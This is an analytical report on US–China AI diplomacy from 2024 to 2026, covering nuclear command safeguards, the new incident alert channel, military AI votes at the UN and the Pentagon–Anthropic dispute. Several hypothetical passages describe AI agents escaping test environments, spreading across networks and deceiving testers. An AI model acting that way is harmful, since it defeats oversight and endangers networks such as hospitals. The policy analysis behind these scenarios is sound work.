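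In the same section, Congress describes early warning networks and planning as opportunities for AI. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, reads it as allowing AI in early warning while leaving final authorization to humans. That reading fits the text well, but section 1638 is a statement of policy. It sets no test for whether AI has compromised a safeguard, and it imposes no reporting duty or penalty.

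The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review still contains the broadest American promise, because its word "informing" could cover warning and advice. But the promise is policy rather than law, so a president could drop it without asking Congress. In 2023, legislators from both parties tried to make it law. ExecutiveGov reported that their bill would have barred federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control".

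A stricter ban advanced in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act for fiscal year 2027 that would prohibit AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed something similar in March, arguing that the decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief" (Office of Senator Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, was still a bill, so the committee's ban was not yet law.

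The committee's draft has much the same gap as the Lima sentence, because it covers the decision but not the analysis behind it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. Bill text from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) also classes any use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as a "high-consequence" application, a category broad enough to include a warning system.

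China has published principles but apparently no comparable law. Its most relevant public commitments are the Lima sentence and the November 2025 white paper, and neither specifies which tasks software may perform or who must check its work. The Chinese military may well have strict internal rules, since the Communist Party is reluctant to let anything but its own leadership control these weapons, but outsiders cannot read those rules. They can read American laws and budget requests, though the details of American nuclear command are also secret.

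### Why outsiders could not check compliance

Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program assessed the latest warning. On-site inspectors would see officers at their desks in either case and could not easily tell how much those officers relied on the software. If inspectors examined the code, engineers could show them one copy and run a different one, or install another version the next day. Even an honest government would have to update its software regularly, so an inspection would soon be out of date.

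Neither government is likely to let inspectors in, and both have good reason not to. A rival that understood the warning software would know better how to deceive or disable it. Proving that humans were in control could therefore make a country's nuclear forces more vulnerable, and might give its leaders more reason to fire early in a crisis.

A government may also not know whether it is keeping the spirit of its promise. Williams writes that most developers of frontier models do not know how nuclear forces operate, and that many of the people who run those forces or set policy for them understand advanced AI poorly. Officials could sincerely report that a human makes every decision and not realize how much their analysts had come to depend on an AI program.

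The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". Williams suggests that countries start by reviewing their own systems, and wants all nuclear-armed states to extend nuclear fail-safe reviews to AI. These reviews are independent, periodic checks of whether weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental or unauthorized use. Washington and Beijing could each carry one out without showing the other any code. They could then exchange a few general rules, for example that no warning reaches the leader as a confirmed attack until data from two kinds of sensor, analyzed by separate software, both indicate an attack. Neither could verify that the other was following such a rule, but it would cover the warning stage, where the 1983 false alarm occurred. The two presidents made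 no promises about that stage.

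## The lapse of 2025 and the new dialogue of 2026

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, officials from the two countries had no regular forum for discussing rules like these. The Geneva talks had not led to a second round, and the Lima statement had created no working group. The new administration could let the dialogue lapse without cancelling anything, and it scheduled no meeting for more than a year.

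### Why the talks lapsed

Sullivan says he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. He had helped build the channel he was defending, but the administration's behavior in 2025 fits his account. Its AI Action Plan that July criticized international efforts to govern AI, and in September the administration told the Security Council that it rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

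Those objections were to international bodies, so they do not explain why Washington would not meet China alone. A better clue is Berkowitz's (2026) report, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that Trump describes beating China as what matters most in AI. An official who believed that would see little use in comparing safety methods with China, and some risk of helping it.

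The two governments were talking often about other subjects. Their economic officials had held eight rounds of trade consultations by September 2026, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. One of Washington's biggest AI decisions about China in those months was to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip there, which was a matter of exports rather than safety.

Beijing does not seem to have pushed hard for a second round either. It spent much of its effort in 2025 on the new UN bodies and on its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, where Washington could not set the agenda. If Sullivan is right that China's leaders felt little urgency at the time, neither government badly wanted the talks to continue.

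### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 the hacking ability of Mythos, a model built by the American company Anthropic, caused alarm and gave both governments a reason to reconsider. Chinese officials in Geneva had treated runaway AI as an academic worry, but a model that can break into computers is much easier to take seriously. Banks, hospitals and ministries in the two countries run some of the same software, so a flaw that an AI system finds in one country may well exist in the other. A criminal group with such a model could attack either country, and Bessent wanted the talks to address this kind of danger.

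Beijing may also have wanted talks in order to find out what the Americans knew. An American company had built the model, so Chinese officials had to consider that the US government might use something like it against them before China had an equivalent.

China's return fits both American explanations of its behavior in Geneva. Sullivan thought Chinese officials were sincerely unconvinced of the danger, and better evidence may have persuaded them. If Remler is right, China would also want to talk once an American model had pulled ahead in a field as sensitive as hacking.

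In Beijing that May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would open a dialogue on AI. They discussed guardrails but signed nothing on the subject, as Stan (2026) noted in September in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Stan added that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped.

The same summit produced more on trade than on AI. The two leaders chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On AI they only promised to talk, much like the promise made at Woodside in 2023. The comparison also suggests that alarm about Mythos was not the only reason for the new AI dialogue. Trump and Xi were already rebuilding a working relationship on tariffs and farm goods, and without it they might have had no occasion to discuss AI.

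### The New York talks

Senior officials followed up on the promise four months later. On 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, Bessent met Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

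Other coverage made the idea sound more settled. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to a formal dialogue, with an emergency hotline, to build a common view of major risks such as runaway AI agents. Bessent told reporters that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. He may have been describing an agreement in principle that the Chinese side wanted its president to announce.

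The Chinese government said less. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of the trade consultations. On 24 September, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said that He Lifeng and Bessent, as their countries' lead officials, had held a "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism. His remarks, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, do not mention an alert system.

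The spokesman used the word "first" even though China's Foreign Ministry had called the Geneva talks the "first meeting" of a dialogue in 2024. He may have meant only the first under the trade mechanism. Either way, Beijing was starting a new series of talks under a different ministry, and no further meeting in the Geneva series could be expected.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi's state visit to Washington began three days after the New York talks. When he met Trump at the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

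The White House announced both late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times quotes its passage on AI. China's version appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "A dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
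| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next round to be held in November" |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

These two readouts describe the same agreement, unlike those from Woodside and Geneva. Both mention benefits as well as risks, which suits Beijing's interest in development and Trump's in growth. Both also call the November meeting the "next" one, so the two governments apparently counted New York as the first.

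The two governments used different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If Xi did agree, Chinese officials did not adopt the new term. Xinhua wrote "AI", as did Wang Yi's October proposal for shared global rules. The difference probably does no harm while both terms mean the same thing. But neither government has published a definition, so it could become awkward if someone later argued that an "SI incident" has to involve an unusually powerful system.

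The difference over timing affects how to judge what followed. Under the Chinese wording, the two countries would hold a round of the dialogue in November, whereas the American wording commits them only to an "exchange" by then, which could be shorter and less formal. The Korea Times took this exchange to mean the meeting Trump and Xi were expected to have in Shenzhen. On that reading, the two presidents could fulfill the American promise by discussing AI for a few minutes, while the Chinese version seems to call for officials and an agenda.

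### An alert channel without instructions

Bessent has given the fullest public description of the channel. Each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The description omits most of what an official would need to know to use the channel.

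| Question | Public answer as of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What is the channel for? | Warnings about serious AI incidents |
| Whose incidents? | Those involving the sender's own models |
| How serious must an incident be? | None |
| Who sends and receives the warnings? | None |
| How soon must a warning go out? | "Promptly", with no deadline |
| What must the receiving government do? | None |
| What happens if a government stays silent? | None |

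Suppose an AI agent at an American company gets out of its test environment and starts breaking into Chinese hospital networks. The company has to notice and tell the US government. Officials have to decide that the incident is serious enough to warn China about, and one of them needs the authority to send the warning, perhaps on a Sunday night. Somebody in Beijing has to be on duty, believe the message and know which hospitals to call. A delay at any of these points could make the warning useless.

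Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison overlooks the role of private companies, which run most of the leading AI models, whereas Washington and Moscow commanded their own missiles. A government can warn its rival only about what its own companies have told it or what its agencies have found out.

The threshold for issuing a warning is hard to set. Advanced models often misbehave in small ways during testing, so a low threshold will produce so many warnings that the people receiving them will stop paying attention. But if the threshold is high, the first warning may arrive after the victims have noticed the damage and decided who is to blame.

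Governments also have reasons to stay silent. A warning would reveal that a company had lost control of its model, and perhaps which flaw the model had exploited. Officials might prefer to wait until engineers had fixed the flaw, but by then the other country would have lost its best chance to protect itself. They would have even more reason to stay silent if the model belonged to their own military or intelligence services.

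The hardest case is the one that worries Xiao Qian, in which one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack. A message saying "this was an accident" would be valuable if it were true, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. To be believed, the sender would have to include something the other side could check, such as the addresses of the computers involved, or take a visible step such as shutting them down. That means giving a rival technical details about its AI system during a crisis. The two governments would do better to agree beforehand on the minimum each would share, but there is no public sign that they have.

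It is also unclear how this line relates to the military ones. In September the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). If an AI agent interfered with a naval radar, either channel could handle it. If each government chose a different one, two groups of officials might spend the first hour giving different accounts of the same event.

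### The agenda for November

Chinese commentary listed many of the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that a person involved in the Chinese negotiations had blamed the gaps on a very tight schedule in September. The two sides therefore planned to take up specifics in November. Its article, which Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, sets out three possible subjects for the November talks.

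The first subject is a shared way of classifying risks, including which kinds of model behavior count as a severe loss of control. The second is a set of rules for reporting incidents, covering what to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Bessent has spoken of being able to send a warning, but not of a penalty for failing to send one. The third is a wider discussion in which China takes full part and more countries have a voice. This resembles the shared global rules that Wang Yi proposed in October and is likely to meet the same American resistance.

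The article is more specific than any official Chinese statement on the channel so far, but Yuyuan Tantian is not the Chinese government, and an article like this can be a way to float ideas without committing to them. It also reported that people involved in US–China AI work were more optimistic than a few months earlier. One of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could move first while Washington went more slowly. California can regulate companies, including several that build leading models, but it cannot conduct foreign policy, so it could at most try out rules that the two governments might later adopt.

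Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Besides the alert channel, he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of the technology.

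Pre-release testing was the most substantial item on either list. Developers and government institutes test whether a model can, for example, help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and whether it tries to deceive the people testing it. Learning how the other country does this would help each government judge whether the other's warnings and assurances were credible. Fick had already suggested something similar soon after Geneva.

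The two sides could share general methods fairly safely, such as how to isolate a model during a test or how many attempts to give it. The test questions are more sensitive. A detailed test of whether a model can design a weapon amounts to a list of what a weapon designer needs to know, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass. Americans who share McGuire's fear that Beijing wants the talks for access to technology would object to sharing anything beyond general methods. Bessent said only that he "expected" an exchange, which left both governments free to share very little.

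In a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the next discussions should go further and address what developers must do before they release a system. Companies can ignore the results if the two countries only compare tests, but they could not ignore a shared list of requirements. Such a list would need a US president willing to impose requirements on American companies.

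### Economic officials in place of technology officials

The new dialogue differs from Geneva in who leads it as much as in what it covers.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York and Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | A White House technology official and a State Department envoy | The Treasury secretary |
| Chinese lead | The head of a Foreign Ministry department | A vice premier |
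| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | Trade consultations, then a summit |
| Chip controls | Ruled out by Washington, raised anyway by Chinese officials | Kept out of the AI discussion |
| Result | Two readouts | A dialogue and an agreed incident channel |
| Next meeting | No date | November |

Bessent and He can speak for their presidents in a way the Geneva delegations could not, and they already meet regularly about trade. That probably helps explain how an American proposal on a Sunday became an agreement between presidents by the end of the week. The trade setting may also have made it easier to keep chips out of the AI discussion. Chinese officials in Geneva had only a single one-day meeting in which to complain about export controls, while in New York they could have raised them in another session, with an American official who had more influence over them.

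Putting AI under the trade talks has drawbacks. Neither Bessent nor He is a technical expert. Unless they bring in specialists from the agencies that test models, the second attempt could repeat the weakness that Asia Society saw in Geneva, even with more senior officials. The dialogue also now depends on the trade relationship, so either side could postpone AI talks over a tariff dispute, much as China suspended the nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan.

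### Whether the November round took place

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The public evidence that their governments also held a separate round of the AI dialogue is weak. Bessent had said in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and he was there, so some discussion among officials is quite likely. But neither government appears to have named participants, published an agenda or issued a readout of a separate session. Five days after the summit, a Caixin photo caption still described the next round as due in November, but it could have been out of date.

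The Board of Trade, which the two governments had also put into operation in September, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting on the day of the Shenzhen summit and said that an agricultural working group would meet soon. If AI officials had held a comparable meeting, both governments would have had good reason to mention it.

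The leaders' meeting lasted about an hour and covered tariffs, farm purchases, Iran and oil shipments as well as AI. Trump told NBC afterward that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported.

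By early December, the US had at least loosely kept its promise of an "exchange" by November, but China may not have kept its promise of a "round". The two governments had still not publicly settled the specifics that negotiators postponed in September. Neither has announced that the incident channel is open. It may exist as a pair of phone numbers that officials prefer not to publicize, but a channel meant to calm a crisis works better if the people who might need it know about it.

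### Guardrails, chips and the next summit

Supporters of the September agreement had seen it as the part of the Washington summit most likely to last. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that analysts thought it mattered more in the long run than the extended tariff truce. That comparison is weak evidence, since the truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A stronger argument for the agreement is that the American administration proposed this channel itself, after showing little interest in talks with China. The idea now has backing from both American parties, which the Geneva talks never had.

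Skeptics can point to Trump's statements. After the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen, he spoke against strict regulation on the same day he endorsed "minimum guardrails". The two positions are compatible if a minimum guardrail is something like an incident channel, which does not slow any company down. A guardrail that delayed a release would be much harder to reconcile with his statements.

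Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. In Geneva, it was the Americans who worried about runaway systems. Xi's concern may well be genuine, but it also suits China, because limits on the most advanced models would slow the United States, as the leader, more than China. American officials therefore now have the same reason to suspect a trap that Chinese officials had in 2024.

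The Commerce Department restricted remote access to American chips days before Xi hosted Trump, which tested the relationship a little. The two presidents still met and discussed AI, so Beijing did not make the discussion conditional on access to chips. But it had other reasons to hold the summit, including tariffs and its role as host. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said the two sides might prefer to build trust on something easier, such as farm trade, before turning to AI and export controls.

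Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government appears to have announced an AI session there. The trade truce expires less than a month later. The two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, according to BigGo Finance. If that agreement failed, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue would also have to handle the tariff dispute.

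## Extending human control from nuclear weapons to other military uses of AI

In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither man was likely ever to face. Bessent said that Trump and Xi made a much wider promise in Shenzhen in November 2026, that humans will be involved in military decisions that use AI. If they did, they extended the nuclear principle to conventional war, where armed forces make thousands of decisions a day and already leave some of them to software. Other governments had been asking the United States and China to endorse something similar since 2023, and by early 2026 both were refusing.

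### A declaration and three summits

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed its "call to action", which committed them to little. At the summit, the United States also published its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). States that endorse the declaration agree to test military AI systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

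The February version also included the US commitment to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The declaration no longer contained that commitment when other states began endorsing it in November. Most of the governments the US hoped would join had no nuclear weapons, so the promise meant little coming from them, and Biden's officials were by then raising the issue directly with China. More than 50 states had joined by the end of 2024, but China had not.

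The formula appeared again in the "Blueprint for Action" at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint, but China declined to sign it. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the summit's text. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present did so. The text's principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command.

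China and the United States probably had different reasons for refusing in Spain. China had already turned down the Seoul text, so its position was unchanged. The American position had changed a great deal in 17 months, and votes at the UN show when that change happened.

### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly votes on military AI separately from civilian AI. In December 2024 the United States and China both voted for its main resolution on military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. A year later the Assembly adopted a new version by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against this version, but China did not. The American delegation said the resolution risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

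On 1 December 2025 the Assembly also adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which Mexico had proposed. In it, the Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over all their nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it. China was not, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

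| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, November 2023 | Led | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | For | For |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Against | Did not oppose |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
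| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### Affirming a principle and voting against it

The United States and China declined to support the nuclear resolution, but this did not contradict the sentence they agreed to in Lima. The resolution goes well beyond that sentence, covering sensors, warning software and communications. A government can sincerely want a person to make the final decision and still reject requirements for every system that feeds into it.

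Scope probably matters more to China than to the United States, and China had probably balked at the scope of the Seoul text too. The United States, Britain and France all voted against the resolution, but they could hardly have objected to its scope alone, because their own 2022 commitment also covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A likelier obstacle for them is the disarmament language that accompanies the demand. The preamble to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the "only absolute guarantee" against their use, and the demand applies "pending the total elimination" of the weapons. States that rely on nuclear deterrence tend to vote against such language whatever else the text contains. China officially favors eventual elimination, so it had less reason to oppose this part,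 which may be why it abstained.

The forum also matters because two governments issuing a bilateral statement choose its words, decide what they mean and have no obligation to follow up. A UN resolution usually returns the next year, often with stronger wording, and gives more than a hundred governments a text to cite when pressing nuclear-armed states. RSIS credits the nuclear resolution with establishing a platform for continuing discussion of how much control humans keep. A nuclear power might see that platform as the best reason to vote against the resolution.

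The Trump administration may well have opposed the military AI resolution simply because it was a UN measure, since it used almost the same argument against the UN's panel on civilian AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. That same week, he and Xi agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue.

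The difference showed again in the week of the Shenzhen summit, when UN talks on autonomous weapons were ending. The previous autumn, 156 states had backed a resolution asking negotiators to complete the elements of an agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the talks produced a commitment to develop rules by 2028. CNA's version adds that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome, which leaves open whether any rules would be legally binding. In the same few days that American diplomats helped weaken this multilateral text on human control of weapons, the Treasury secretary announced a bilateral understanding on the same subject.

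### What Bessent said and what Beijing published

The public case for a Shenzhen understanding on military AI rests on an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. The White House does not appear to have published a text that contains it. Bessent called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and described it in three ways, all of which AsiaOne quotes:

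- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

China's readout contains nothing like this. In the version Xinhua released on the day of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but he does not mention armed forces or weapons. Xinhua presents these statements as Xi's own view. The points it attributes to both sides are that the meeting was positive and that the two governments will draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The Chinese military's website carried the same text without additions.

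Bessent may have been right despite the omission. China's first readout from Lima also left out military AI, and the ministry published the missing sentence a few hours later. The leaders may have discussed the subject in Shenzhen and left their staff to write it down. Bessent also said twice that both presidents had agreed.

Still, several things suggest that the agreement was looser than he made it sound. Stan reports that China's readout of the September summit already had Xi saying that "AI must be kept under human control", so his sentence about human control was not new. Military AI was not among the subjects that Bessent had listed for Shenzhen in his speech the week before, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Trump also told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi had not defined the guardrails they had discussed, which is hard to reconcile with a specific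 agreement on military operations.

American accounts of Xi's views also need checking against Chinese accounts. Hours before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi then proposed that the two sides jointly prevent its misuse.

Most likely, Xi repeated his general line about human control, Trump or Bessent applied it to the military, and nobody on the Chinese side objected. That would have some value, but it would be a weaker commitment than the one made in Lima, where both governments published nearly identical sentences. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

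Bessent runs the Treasury, so he cannot give orders to anyone who operates a weapon. Xinhua's list of senior Chinese officials at the meeting includes party leaders, the foreign minister and He Lifeng, but no military officer. A sentence on military AI in the action plan that the two sides agreed to write would be much better evidence than the interview.

### Three wordings and three kinds of weapon

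Bessent's remarks on television are the only wording available. It would be unfair to read them as if lawyers had drafted them, but the three versions would permit quite different things.

The first covers "any" military decision, from bombing a city to rerouting a fuel truck. The second covers only "major" actions and rules out AI that is "autonomous". The third covers the launch of a major operation but leaves open what happens afterwards. All three depend on how much a person must do to count as "involved". An officer could choose each target, approve a machine's choice, monitor the system and be ready to stop it, or turn it on and leave it unsupervised.

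| | "Any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defense on automatic | Covers every interception | Probably doesn't apply to a single interception | Probably doesn't apply |
| Drone swarm | Covers every target | Depends on whether each strike or the whole attack counts | A person must order the attack, but drones may choose targets |
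| Cyber operation | Covers every step, if a military unit runs it | Depends on damage that nobody can predict well | A person must start it, but software may decide how far it spreads |

#### Missile defense

A ship under attack from a salvo of missiles may have less than a minute to respond, which is too little time for the crew to consider each missile separately. The US Navy's Aegis system therefore has an automatic mode in which the computer picks out threats and fires at them. A sailor turns the mode on and can turn it off. If that does not count as human involvement, the broadest version of the promise of human control would require the Navy to give up a defense it has had for decades, which no American president would agree to do.

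Having a person present does not guarantee a good decision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries with human crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Automation bias is as much of a problem in air defense as in nuclear warning, and crews have even less time to overcome it.

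An error in interception usually has smaller consequences than an error in a decision about nuclear weapons. An unnecessary interception wastes a missile or, in the worst case, destroys an aircraft. A state can reasonably accept more automation in interception than in nuclear decisions, so a promise should not treat the two in the same way.

#### A drone swarm

Jamming, as well as the need for speed, pushes militaries to make drone swarms autonomous. If an enemy cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone is useless unless it can find and attack a target by itself. A force that launches a thousand drones also does not have enough pilots to fly each one.

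This example matters most to the two countries because they would be most likely to use such weapons against each other in a war over Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, spoke of filling the Taiwan Strait with unmanned systems to slow a Chinese invasion. If Paparo or a successor ordered such an attack and the drones then chose which ships to hit, Bessent's third version would allow it because a human would have launched the operation, but his second version might not. Each strike on a landing craft would be minor, but several hundred in an hour would amount to one of the largest naval actions since the Second World War.

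A Chinese commander would face the same question. Neither government could safely assume that the other would choose the stricter reading, so each has to prepare for an enemy whose drones keep fighting after losing their communication links. Neither government faces that pressure over nuclear decisions, because delegating them to a computer would not give either side a comparable advantage in battle.

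#### A cyber operation

Cyber operations fit Bessent's terms worst. Suppose a military unit tells an AI agent to break into the computers that run an enemy's ports. The agent tries thousands of approaches over several weeks, copies itself onto other networks, and eventually shuts something down. The officer who approved the mission knows little about these steps. It may not be clear that the operation was "major" until a hospital that shared a network with the port loses power.

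The word "military" is also a problem. Civilian intelligence agencies carry out many intrusions, and a break-in can serve espionage for years before anyone uses it for sabotage. If the understanding covers only armed forces, either state could assign the work to a civilian agency. Bessent gave no sign that he thought the agreement settled these questions. In the same interview, he said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models for cyberattacks and that the best defense was for American labs to keep their lead.

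### The rules the two militaries already have

Both governments could comply with the narrowest version of the Shenzhen understanding without changing their published policies. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon chose the word "appropriate" because it can mean different things for different weapons.

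As its main safeguard, the directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks are exempt, and this exemption covers missile defense. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities. A swarm that chooses its own targets would normally need a review, but could pass it.

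China's position sounds stricter but may well be more permissive. China has said for years that it favors a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But in papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it described these weapons so narrowly that few armies would want them. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention for its entire mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself until its behavior exceeds what people expected. The 2022 paper called systems with these characteristics "unacceptable" and classed others as acceptable if they remain under human control and a person can suspend them at any time.

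If a weapon must meet all five of China's conditions to be unacceptable, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. A drone swarm that chooses its targets but obeys an order to return would not be prohibited. The broader wording of China's November 2025 white paper would not clearly prohibit it either.

Both policies reject a weapon that nobody supervises and nobody can stop. Commanders have their own reason to reject such a weapon, since it might attack them. The armed forces of both countries are interested in using the autonomy that the policies allow, and Bessent's wording does not clearly forbid any system that either is known to want. He said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is true on the narrow reading because neither country would have to give anything up.

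The two governments could make a stricter promise, for instance that a named officer must approve the area, duration and type of target for any attack by autonomous drones, and that the drones must stop when the time runs out. That would limit how far a swarm could go after losing contact but still allow ships to defend themselves. It would be about as hard to verify as the Lima promise, since an outsider who saw a drone hit a ship could not tell what the drone's instructions had been.

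### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Meanwhile, the Trump administration spent much of 2026 refusing to let a supplier set a similar limit. Anthropic, which built Mythos, wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation 2 to 1 on 25 September and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

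In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). But the appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

The appeals ruling came a day after Trump received Xi at the White House. The US government would not promise an American company to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should believe a similar promise. The Pentagon would answer that it objected to a contractor having a veto, and some evidence supports this. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement, but insisted that it be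 free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. A president setting a limit for the armed forces is also in a different position from a company trying to set one.

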